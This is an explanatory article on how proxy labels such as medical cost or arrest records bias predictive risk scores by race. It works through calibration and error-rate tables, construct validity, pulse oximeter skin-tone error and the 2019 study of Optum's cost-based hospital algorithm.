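# Proxy Labels and Race as a Predictor: How Predictive Systems Mismeasure People

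## Risk scores, labels and what they stand for

A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person to estimate how likely some event is. Hospitals use risk scores to pick patients for extra care. Courts consult them when deciding whom to release before trial, schools use them to find students who may not finish, and some welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. Developers build the models from past records, which contain only what some institution had a reason to write down, such as bills, arrests and diplomas. The institution usually wants to know something else, such as how ill a person is or whether a student needs help. Much of the argument over racial bias in predictive systems is about this gap between what is recorded and what the institution wants to know, and about what follows when it is wider for one group than for another.

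### From past records to a decision

A hypothetical school district wants to help ninth-graders before they fall too far behind. Analysts pull the files of students who started high school some years ago. From each file they copy what the schools knew at the end of eighth grade: attendance, test scores, suspensions and moves between schools. These are the predictors, which machine-learning writers also call features. The analysts then copy one later fact, whether the student graduated within four years. This is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Wisconsin has run a statewide dropout model of the same general kind.

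A fitting procedure now searches for the formula that predicts the label from the predictors with the least total error across all the old files. The formula may be a weighted sum, with a set number of points for each week of absence, or it may be thousands of branching rules. Either way, the procedure can use only the analysts' columns.

The district runs the formula on this year's ninth-graders, whose outcomes aren't known yet, and gets a score for each of them, such as a 60% chance of not graduating on time. Someone still has to choose a cutoff above which a student goes on a counselor's list, and that choice may depend more on how many places the program has than on anything about the students. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hospital program in which patients with the top few percent of scores get a fast track into extra care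 and the lowest scorers are no longer considered. Scoring above the cutoff benefits a patient in that program, whereas in a fraud unit it leads to an investigation.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the district's model gives only two scores, 60% and 10%, and the district flags every student at 60%. Some years later the outcomes for two groups of students look like this (all counts invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
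|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, did not graduate on time | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, graduated on time | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, did not graduate on time | 80 | 60 |
| Not flagged, graduated on time | 720 | 540 |
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |

The base rate is the share of a whole group that has the outcome. Here the outcome is graduating late or not at all, which applies to 200 students in group A and 300 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were flagged. In group A, the model flagged 80 of the 800 students who graduated on time, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, which in group A is 80 of 200, or 40%. People easily confuse the two rates, and "false alarm rate" can mean either.

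Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual outcomes among people who receive the same score. This model has it. Of the students with a score of 60%, exactly 60% failed to graduate on time in both groups, and of those with a score of 10%, exactly 10% did. Yet a student in B who was going to graduate on time anyway was more than twice as likely to end up on the list as a similar student in A. Nobody made a mistake in the fitting. The difference comes out of the base rates, by an identity that holds for any such table:

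false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FDR is the false discovery rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model failed to flag. If two groups have the same false discovery rate but different base rates, their false positive rates will also differ, unless the model misses a larger share of people with the outcome in the higher-base-rate group, by just enough to cancel the effect. So a critic can call the model unfair because of its false positives while its developer calls it fair because of its calibration, and both can be using correct calculations.

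But every figure in the table is calculated as if the label were right, so a student who graduated on time counts as a student who was fine.

### Constructs and proxy labels

The district wanted to know which students need help. Need for help is a construct, something one wants to know about a person that no dataset records directly. On-time graduation is a proxy label, which developers use in place of the construct. Health systems that want to know about health need have trained models to predict the cost of care, because sick people incur medical bills. Courts that want to know about offending get models that predict arrest. Obermeyer and colleagues call the thing a model should predict for a given decision its "ideal target" and the variable it does predict its "actual target."

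A proxy label need not match its construct perfectly to be useful. The problem is label bias, a systematic gap between the two, especially when the gap differs between groups. The table can illustrate this if we assume that everyone who missed graduation had needed help, and that 90 of the 540 unflagged, on-time graduates in group B had also needed help badly but graduated without it, while group A had no such students. Then among students with a score of 10%, a tenth of those in A and a quarter of those in B (150 of 600) needed help. The score is still perfectly calibrated to graduation, but it is biased by the definition in the *Playbook*, which requires that two people with the same score have the same basic needs whatever their race.

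*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) splits model building into two steps, which makes it easier to see where this goes wrong. In the measurement step, the developer assumes some relation between the ideal target, T, and the label, Y. Developers usually assume that T equals Y, often without saying so. In the prediction step, an algorithm learns to predict Y from the predictors, X. Developers can test the prediction step by setting some old files aside and checking how well the formula does on them. They can't test the measurement step this way because nobody has T for those files either, so high accuracy on held-out data is evidence only about how well the model predicts Y.

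The same paper recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and list the concerns that remain. More data or a better algorithm would not resolve these concerns. For the district, they would include students who graduate on time but still needed help, and students who take a fifth year for reasons no counselor could change.

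Sometimes a system relies on a proxy label because nobody can record the construct itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* distinguishes constructs that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behavior, from those that are unmeasured only because of practical barriers, such as health needs that would require a detailed assessment of each patient. A health system that trains on cost has decided, perhaps sensibly, not to pay for those assessments, but a court has no comparable assessment of true criminal behavior that it could pay for.

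Developers also choose labels under pressures that have little to do with the construct. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they chose what to predict. The data scientists mostly made do with existing data. They wanted a label to be valid, simple, predictable and portable to other settings, and to require little time and few resources. When a candidate failed on one of these criteria, they might replace it or combine several outcomes into one. The interviews show how a label can be chosen because a model predicts it well, which does not guarantee that it is more valid than the alternatives. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these practices are.

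### How social scientists measure what they cannot see

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply methods that psychologists and political scientists have long used for measurement problems to predictive systems. Their first example is a person's height. Each measurement is the true height plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the average of enough measurements will be as close to the true height as anyone likes. On dating websites the errors do not average out, because men and women both overstate their height, and men do it more often and by more. A million profiles would give a very precise estimate of the wrong number, and the estimate would be wrong by different amounts for men and women. Label bias has the same form, so a larger training set does not cure it.

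Socioeconomic status is a construct that researchers have to infer, because they can't measure it directly as they can measure height with a tape measure. A researcher who uses income to stand for it assumes some relation between the two, and that assumption fails for an artist with great wealth and a low income. Researchers should write down such assumptions and test them.

Those tests are meant to establish construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is supposed to capture. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a tester must investigate construct validity, using evidence from many sources, whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured. Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree and must be supported by critical reasoning.

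One way to assess a measure is to check whether it covers what it is supposed to measure. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for US courts, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." That definition includes false arrests and omits crimes for which the police arrested no one. Another way is to check whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that this can mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other tools that also rely on arrests, but that agreement wouldn't show whether the scores reflect offending.

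A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Reliability differs from validity and is much easier to check. A model that rated teachers' effectiveness by their students' test scores gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so something was plainly wrong with the ratings. But an arrest record is the same every time a clerk looks it up, so it can be very reliable and still be a poor measure of offending.

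### Missing the right target, hitting the wrong one

A system can fail some groups even when its developers chose the target well. Obermeyer and colleagues distinguish this fault from label bias and give the pulse oximeter as an example. This fingertip clip estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. It shines two wavelengths of light through the finger and converts the pattern of absorption into a percentage. The target is right, because clinicians want to know the oxygen level in arterial blood. A laboratory can measure that level directly in a blood sample, so researchers can find out how far off the clip's estimates are.

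Sjoding and colleagues made that comparison in 2020 in hospital patients whose oximeters showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96%. In one hospital's records, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), the blood sample showed a level below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients. In a second set of patients, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%.

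Race is only a rough guide to skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly, with a spectrophotometer, in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five oximeter models from the health service's program for monitoring Covid patients at home. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker skin. Even this small shift has a large effect near a threshold. When the blood was really at 92% or below, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2 to 26.9% across the five devices for lighter skin, and from 7.6 to 62.2% for darker skin. The shift is harmful at these low oxygen levels because it hides illness. But false alarms became rarer as skin got darker, and at high oxygen levels, where all the devices read too low, the shift made readings more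 accurate. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin.

The *Playbook* says the bias in pulse oximeter readings is likely due to training on mostly White patients. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) attributes it to the hardware. Commercial oximeters use light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and melanin biases the readings. The paper's analysis suggests that single-wavelength sources could minimize the problem. If this is right, testing on a more diverse group of people would do more to reveal the error than to remove it.

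US regulators have proposed something close to revealing it. The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends new performance tests, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. Martin and colleagues note that the draft would allow a gap of 1.5 points between skin tones, about the largest they found. In October, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that finishing the guidance is a second-tier priority for the agency in fiscal 2027.

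Routine checks don't detect a wrong target. A model that predicts medical costs accurately for both Black and White patients will pass them all, but it can still give equally sick patients different scores. The problem becomes visible only when someone states the ideal target and compares the scores with it. Drawing on their work with dozens of organizations, mostly in health care, Obermeyer and colleagues say wrong targets are far more common than missed ones, but they give no count.

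An instrument's error can also become an error in a label. Sleep clinics often grade sleep apnea by counting the interruptions in breathing that come with a large enough drop in oxygen, which an oximeter measures. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two cohorts by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The share of breathing interruptions that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by heart-rate response showed no comparable difference, which suggests that the gap came from the oxygen measurement rather than the breathing. Grades like this go into medical records, and a developer who later trains a model to predict them has a biased label, however good the model is.

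### Two meanings of "proxy"

A proxy label is an outcome that stands in for a construct. In arguments about discrimination, "proxy" more often means a predictor that stands in for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Postcode is the familiar example. A race-blind model does not use race as a predictor, but where neighborhoods are segregated, it can pick up much of the same information from where people live.

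The two meanings can appear in the same paper. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) calls outcomes that reasonably stand in for the ideal target "permissible proxies" and calls quantities a model should not predict, which may be race or gender themselves, "impermissible proxies." Her test compares how well a model predicts each kind.

Mixing up the meanings leads people to fix the wrong thing. A court's risk tool that learns from arrests will still predict arrests even if its developer deletes postcode and anything else that tracks race.

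## How a proxy label turns unequal treatment into unequal scores

Suppose a health system wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most, so it trains a model to predict the cost of each patient's care. Each unit of need produces $1,000 of recorded cost in group A but only $800 in group B, perhaps because patients in group B have more trouble getting appointments. The program takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A patient in group A reaches that cutoff with 12 units of need, while a patient in group B must have 15, which is 25% more.

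The numbers in this example are invented, and the model is assumed to predict every bill to the dollar. A patient in B with 12 units of need gets a score of $9,600 because that is what the patient's care will cost. The program turns away patients in B with 12, 13 or 14 units of need and enrolls patients in A who are no sicker.

### Calibrated for cost, miscalibrated for need

A little algebra shows that this happens with any well-calibrated model. Let T be the construct (need) and Y the label (cost), and suppose that

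Y = k × T + e

Here k is the rate at which need turns into recorded cost, which differs between the groups, and e is noise that averages zero among people in the same group with the same score. Take any score that is calibrated for cost within each group. Among people in one group with a score of s, the average cost is s, by the definition of calibration. It is also k times their average need, because the noise averages out. So

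average need at score s = s ÷ k

and people with the same score have the same average need in both groups only if k is the same in both. In the example, patients in B have 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25 times the need of patients in A at every score. The formula has no term for the algorithm or for the number of records, so a developer can improve both and the gap will stay where it is.

Much the same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of the people who have a disease in group A and 60% in group B, and never diagnose anyone who doesn't have it. Then a 9% predicted chance of a diagnosis means a 10% chance of disease in A and a 15% chance in B.

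### What more data can fix

Real bills also vary for reasons unrelated to group. Suppose bills for patients with the same need in the same group have a standard deviation of $3,000. The average over 100 such patients is typically off by about $300, and the average over 10,000 by about $30. With enough records, the model's prediction for a patient in B with 12 units of need will be very close to $9,600. Averaging removes the noise but not the distortion, as with the heights on dating websites.

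Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work out how using a proxy affects linear regression. If the gap between the true outcome and the proxy is uncorrelated with the predictors and the true outcome, a regression on the proxy recovers the right coefficients on average. If the gap is correlated with a predictor, the coefficients shift and the model's errors become correlated with that predictor, so the model systematically underpredicts for some kinds of people. The estimates are also inconsistent, meaning they don't approach the right values as data accumulate.

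Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that when the label is the true outcome plus independent noise, adding predictors to a model of the label generally improves its predictions of the true outcome too. With label bias, an extra predictor can make predictions of the true outcome worse.

Guerdan and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, class-dependent error, in which the label misses a fixed share of true cases and wrongly marks a fixed share of the rest. If those shares are the same for everyone, the scores may be too high or too low, but they stay in the same order as long as the two shares add up to less than one. A program that takes the top 3% would therefore pick the same people as it would without the error. A program with a fixed cutoff might take far too few, but two people with the same score would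 still have the same true risk, whatever their group. That is no longer guaranteed when the error shares differ by group.

Experiments can help show how much biased labels matter in practice compared with having too few records from a group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test on seven datasets, including income records, COMPAS cases and chest X-rays. The researchers relabeled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, trained models without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered labels. They mainly measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of real positives that the model identifies. Relabeling a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positives widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points in the income data and from 1 to 9 in the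 X-rays. By contrast, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether significantly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons.

Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding more people from a mislabeled group can do harm. With a fifth of positives relabeled, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons for models trained without anyone from the group. This evidence is weak, since only one of the six differences was larger than its own standard deviation. The "unaltered" labels used for comparison are also the ones that came with the datasets, and for COMPAS those are themselves a proxy. The larger finding, that a modest amount of group-linked error can do more damage than a severe shortage of records, doesn't depend on either point. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation (2026)*, on models that outline regions in images, cites similar earlier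 work showing that models are robust to random labeling errors but sensitive to systematic ones, even at modest scales.

### Leaving race out

A race-blind model can avoid passing on the label's bias, but only under conditions that rarely hold. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and equally sick, and the predictors measure need exactly but carry no information about group. The model can then predict costs only at the average rate of $900 per unit of need, so patients in both groups reach a predicted cost of $12,000 at about 13.3 units. The label is still biased, but the model can't predict lower costs for one group because the predictors don't distinguish its patients from the other group's.

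Suppose instead that the only predictor is last year's cost, and that need is stable from year to year. A patient in A with 12 units of need and a patient in B with 15 units each cost $12,000 last year and will cost $12,000 next year. The best race-blind prediction for both is $12,000, so the full 25% gap in need returns. This happens without a race column because the unequal treatment that lowered the label also lowered the predictor.

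Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues fit this account. The researchers measured how well the remaining predictors could identify the protected attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the four comparisons where this figure was above 0.9, relabeling all the positives produced the widest gaps. In the COMPAS data and a set of employment records, where it was just under 0.7, the same relabeling did not significantly change the gap. In those two datasets, the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group as well, because the models could not easily tell the groups apart.

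Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a formula for how much bias gets through. They assume that the error in the label depends only on group, here men and women, and they measure a model's bias by comparing its scores for male and female versions of the same application. Then

bias of the model = bias it would have with correct labels + (gap in the labels × how far the predictors give away the group)

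The predictors give some probability that the applicant is a man. The last factor is this probability for the male version minus the probability for the female version. It is 0 if the predictors reveal nothing about gender and close to 1 if they reveal it almost perfectly.

To measure it in real data, Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each with a reviewers' score between 4 and 20. They treated those scores as the truth and made biased labels from them by adding points for men and subtracting them for women. The predictors were mostly embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and they left out explicit gender. Given one man and one woman at random, a model could still tell which was which from these predictors 99.6% of the time. The last factor in the formula came to 0.91. So if the biased labels gave men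 an average bonus of one point and women an average penalty of one point, about 1.8 points of that two-point difference would reappear in the model's scores.

A model can show bias of this kind even when its labels are fine, so the first term in the formula can mislead an investigator. In the admissions data, a model trained on the original scores favored the female version of an application by 0.64 points, give or take 0.56. Isley and colleagues suspect that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission and correlated with gender, so the model used gender cues in its place. They say this could also explain why Amazon's internal hiring algorithm penalized résumés containing terms like "women's". Most commentators blamed biased hiring records, which would need a different fix.

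### Where the gap comes from

In the cost example, the gap comes from unequal access. Some patients need care but never make the visit that would have generated a bill. Any label that counts services used has this weakness, because it combines need with the ability to get help.

Unequal detection is a different problem, in which a person has a condition but the record omits it because nobody checked for it. Researchers can measure this for diabetes in the United States because a national health survey tests participants' blood and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used data from about 18,000 participants from 2011 to 2018 and trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They compared its scores with a fuller label that counted anyone with a positive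 blood test or a diagnosis. The model underestimated diabetes in every group, but more so for Black, Asian and Hispanic participants than for White ones. Because the model already used race as a predictor, this shows that including race does not fix a biased label either.

Mikhaeil and colleagues model the same problem with a threshold. In their model, a doctor diagnoses diabetes only when its severity passes a certain level, which is higher for people without health insurance. An uninsured person with a moderate case is then recorded as healthy. Because insurance rates differ by race, this can produce a racial gap even if no one treats patients differently by race.

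A record can also understate or overstate an event that someone did notice, as with the sleep-apnea grades based on oximeter readings. Unequal recording can also depend on where officials spend their time. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study by Cai and colleagues, who used phone movement to estimate how often people speed and found that ticketing still varied between neighborhoods after they adjusted for speeding. Where officials record more of what happens in one group, k is larger for that group, and the same score corresponds to less of the underlying behavior. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness (2018)* makes this point about models that predict arrests or convictions, which can overstate the risk of reoffending for minorities.

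When a label records a human decision, such as a hiring choice or an admissions score, it can carry over unequal treatment from that decision. Economists have shown such treatment by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In an early study described by Isley and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that names suggesting a Black applicant drew significantly fewer callbacks than names suggesting a White one. A developer who used those callbacks as labels would be training a model on outcomes that differed by name for the same résumé.

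### When earlier decisions change the outcome

Guerdan and colleagues show all of this in a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. The diagram has five elements: the predictors, other information that a human may see but the model does not, the decision, the target T and the label Y. Unequal access, detection, recording and judgement are all forms of what they call outcome measurement error, another name for label bias. It can arise in any prediction task, even one where the decision doesn't affect what the model predicts, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal.

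In most disputed uses, the decision affects the outcome. A tutoring program changes who graduates, and a judge who detains a defendant changes whether that person can be arrested again. The diagram then needs arrows from the decision to both T and Y. These effects introduce four more sources of bias, which Guerdan and colleagues call intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding.

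Intervention effects arise because past help changed the outcomes that a model learns from. If a school tutored some struggling students and they graduated on time, its files may show their poor attendance and their graduation but not the tutoring. A model trained on those files will score the next such students as fairly safe, even though the district wanted to know what would happen without tutoring. According to earlier work that Guerdan and colleagues cite, models that predict recorded outcomes in this setting underestimate the risk for the people who would gain most from help. The direction of any group bias also depends on the label. If a group received more care in the past, its costs are higher and a model that predicts cost will rate it as needier, whereas extra tutoring improves a group's graduation record and leads a model that predicts dropout to rate it as less needy.

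Receiving help can also change how often a label is wrong, and in which direction. The main example in Guerdan, Coston and colleagues' *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), a companion paper, is a patient who has an undiagnosed heart attack outside a care program. In the program, closer care would have prevented the heart attack, but a doctor would have wrongly diagnosed one. The paper also reanalyzes data on a program that used predicted cost to choose patients. The cost label wrongly marked 37% of all patients without high need as needy, and 64% of enrolled patients without high need. It missed 38% of all high-need patients, but 13% of those enrolled. The likely reason is that enrolled patients get closer supervision, which costs money whether or not they are very ill.

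Selective labels are outcomes that exist in the data for only some people. A child-welfare agency learns whether a child ends up in foster care only if it investigates the case, and a court sees new arrests only among defendants it released. Because agencies don't choose cases at random, the people with recorded outcomes can differ from everyone else, and the resulting distortion is called selection bias.

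This is harder to repair when there is confounding, meaning that an unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose loan officers required applicants in group B to make a better impression in interviews, and that impression did predict repayment. The B borrowers in the bank's files would then be safer than other B applicants with the same paperwork, and a model trained on those files would understate the risk of lending to the other applicants. Past unfair treatment would have made the group look less risky than it was, so the group an institution treated worse does not always end up with the worse scores.

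Researchers have mostly studied these systems without accounting for such problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the label was the target, that the human and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 varied the effect of an intervention.

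Later work has mostly tried to correct for these biases or to state exactly what a correction requires. The companion paper offers a method that handles label error, treatment effects and selection together. In its experiments, correcting for only label error or only treatment effects left models unreliable. Users of the method must know the label's error rates or estimate them under further assumptions. In its basic form, the method also assumes that those rates are the same for everyone who received the same treatment, so it can't handle error rates that differ by group unless users combine it with other techniques. Mikhaeil and colleagues treat the true outcome as unknown and statistically model how it turns into the label, which can work well when researchers know a good deal about that process. When they don't, the model can still show how much the predictions change as the assumptions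 change. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels (2026)* addresses how to judge an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when the test data contain outcomes for only some people.

### Why accuracy checks miss it

Costs in groups A and B could differ for two reasons. In the first case, the groups are equally sick, but a unit of need produces $1,000 of cost in A and $800 in B. In the second, a unit of need produces $1,000 in both groups, but patients in B have only four-fifths as much need. If the data contain only bills and details such as age, they can be identical in both cases and produce the same model, with the same scores. But a patient in B at the $12,000 cutoff has 15 units of need in the first case and 12 in the second.

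The usual checks all use some combination of scores, labels and group membership, so they give the same results in both worlds. *Fairness On The Ground (2021)* notes that papers on fairness measures often acknowledge that the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

Adding a fairness rule to the training doesn't solve the problem, because the rule usually relies on the same labels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* reports simulations of lending with biased labels. Requiring equal approval rates removed the disparities when the bias was a simple linear shift in the label, but not when it took other forms. Every other fairness constraint failed whatever form the bias took, because each was computed from the biased label. Equal approval rates can correct a uniform shift because the shift doesn't change the order of people within each group. Approving the same share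 from the top of each group therefore picks the right people, provided that the groups really are alike. If they aren't, equal rates are also wrong, and there is no way to tell from the labels which case applies.

Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside the label. For diabetes, the survey's blood tests provided it, because participants took them whether or not they had a regular doctor. Without a second measurement, a researcher can still ask how much label error would overturn a result. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) for the finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race. A noise level of only 0.04 in the labels could be enough for the tool to fail the calibration test. In a second dataset, from a sentencing commission, the scores had failed the test, and a noise level of 0.03 could have accounted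 for the failure.

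## Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, examined a widely used commercial hospital risk score trained on medical spending. It compared the score with information from outside the label, including patients' diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. Outsiders who study commercial models usually see only the output, but these researchers also had the predictors, the label and the patients' later health, so they could look for a bias and trace its cause. Their comparison has since become the basis of a general audit procedure.

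### The program and its cutoffs

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. They are expensive, so health systems have to ration them. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply commercial tools like this one to roughly 200 million people a year.

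The large academic hospital in the study scored its primary-care patients at each enrollment period. It automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary-care doctor some background from medical records and insurance claims and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

The model's predictors came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The manufacturer had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

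The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers measured health mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, heart failure or kidney failure.

### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients with the same scores also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes.

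Yet the score was well calibrated for cost, which its makers had trained it to predict. Black patients cost only slightly more than White patients with the same score. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two results are consistent because the same amount of illness produced less spending on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 among people with the same specific conditions. Black patients also had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

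Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with 1.9 chronic conditions on average against 1.2, and their scores were too low for people that ill. A comparison of only average scores and costs would have missed this. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540), which might have suggested that the model favored them.

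Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other possible causes. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work and children. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust of doctors. In a trial they cite from Oakland, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributed.

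### What the 46.5% figure means

The study's most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the automatic cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. The simulation repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

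The procedure counts every chronic condition equally and depends on the number of conditions being the right way to rank patients. It also uses the conditions patients had during the year, which nobody could have known when the hospital was choosing whom to enroll. It swaps patients only across race, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never replaces a healthier White patient above it, although the sample had seven times as many White patients as Black patients. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as a forecast of what a fair program would look like.

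The abstract describes a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help," which is easy to misread as the share of Black patients who got help. The figures are actually the Black share of patients above the cutoff, and not all of those patients got help. By definition, about 3% of scores were above the cutoff, but the program enrolled only 1.3% of the sample, including some patients below the cutoff.

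### Three models with different labels

A more realistic test of a remedy is to train a new model. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on a random two-thirds of their data, again without race as an input, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

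The table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' predictive performance "notably similar," which somewhat understates the differences. The chronic-conditions model's top group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the cost model's did, while the cost model's top group accounted for more than a quarter less of the illness. Each model predicted its own label best but was usable for the other two. A developer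 who compared them on accuracy alone would have had no strong reason to prefer one, but the choice determined which patients were in the top group.

The 26.7% is also well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because a model has to predict illness, whereas the simulation used patients' actual illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later tried a different kind of remedy, reanalyzing the study's data with fewer predictors.

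### How much doctors corrected

Doctors had information about their patients that the model lacked, so they might have corrected for its errors. Of the patients enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. To estimate how much the doctors' decisions affected this share, the researchers simulated enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores, at the same rates as the real program. In the simulation, 18.3% of enrolled patients were Black, and the difference was not statistically significant.

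Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have brought the Black share of enrollment to 26.9%. Enrolling those with the most predicted conditions overall, regardless of score, would have brought it to 29.2%. This second group would have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions and 6.7% of all costs, compared with 3.3% and 2.9% for the patients actually enrolled. The program therefore didn't reach the sickest or the most expensive patients especially well. Doctors weren't solely responsible, since enrollment also depended on the clinic a patient used and on rules such as the exclusion of nursing-home residents.

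### The company's response

The paper did not name the product, but news reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. According to Government Technology, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on October 25, 2019, the day *Science* published the paper. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or else stop using it.

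Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading." The company pointed out that the study had confirmed the model's accuracy in predicting cost. It also said that customers were meant to use the cost model alongside many other kinds of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Nobody had disputed the model's accuracy, and the enrollment figures show that doctors' knowledge did little to change the racial makeup of the program, at least at this hospital.

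The manufacturer had been more cooperative in private. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it, the manufacturer repeated their finished analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the same predictors and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

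This is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem, since little else had changed. But the test was a first step on the company's data, and in 2019 the researchers could only hope that a later version of the product would include the improvement. About a sixth of the excess also remained, so Morse claimed more than the test showed in reporting that dropping cost as a stand-in for need "would eliminate the racial bias".

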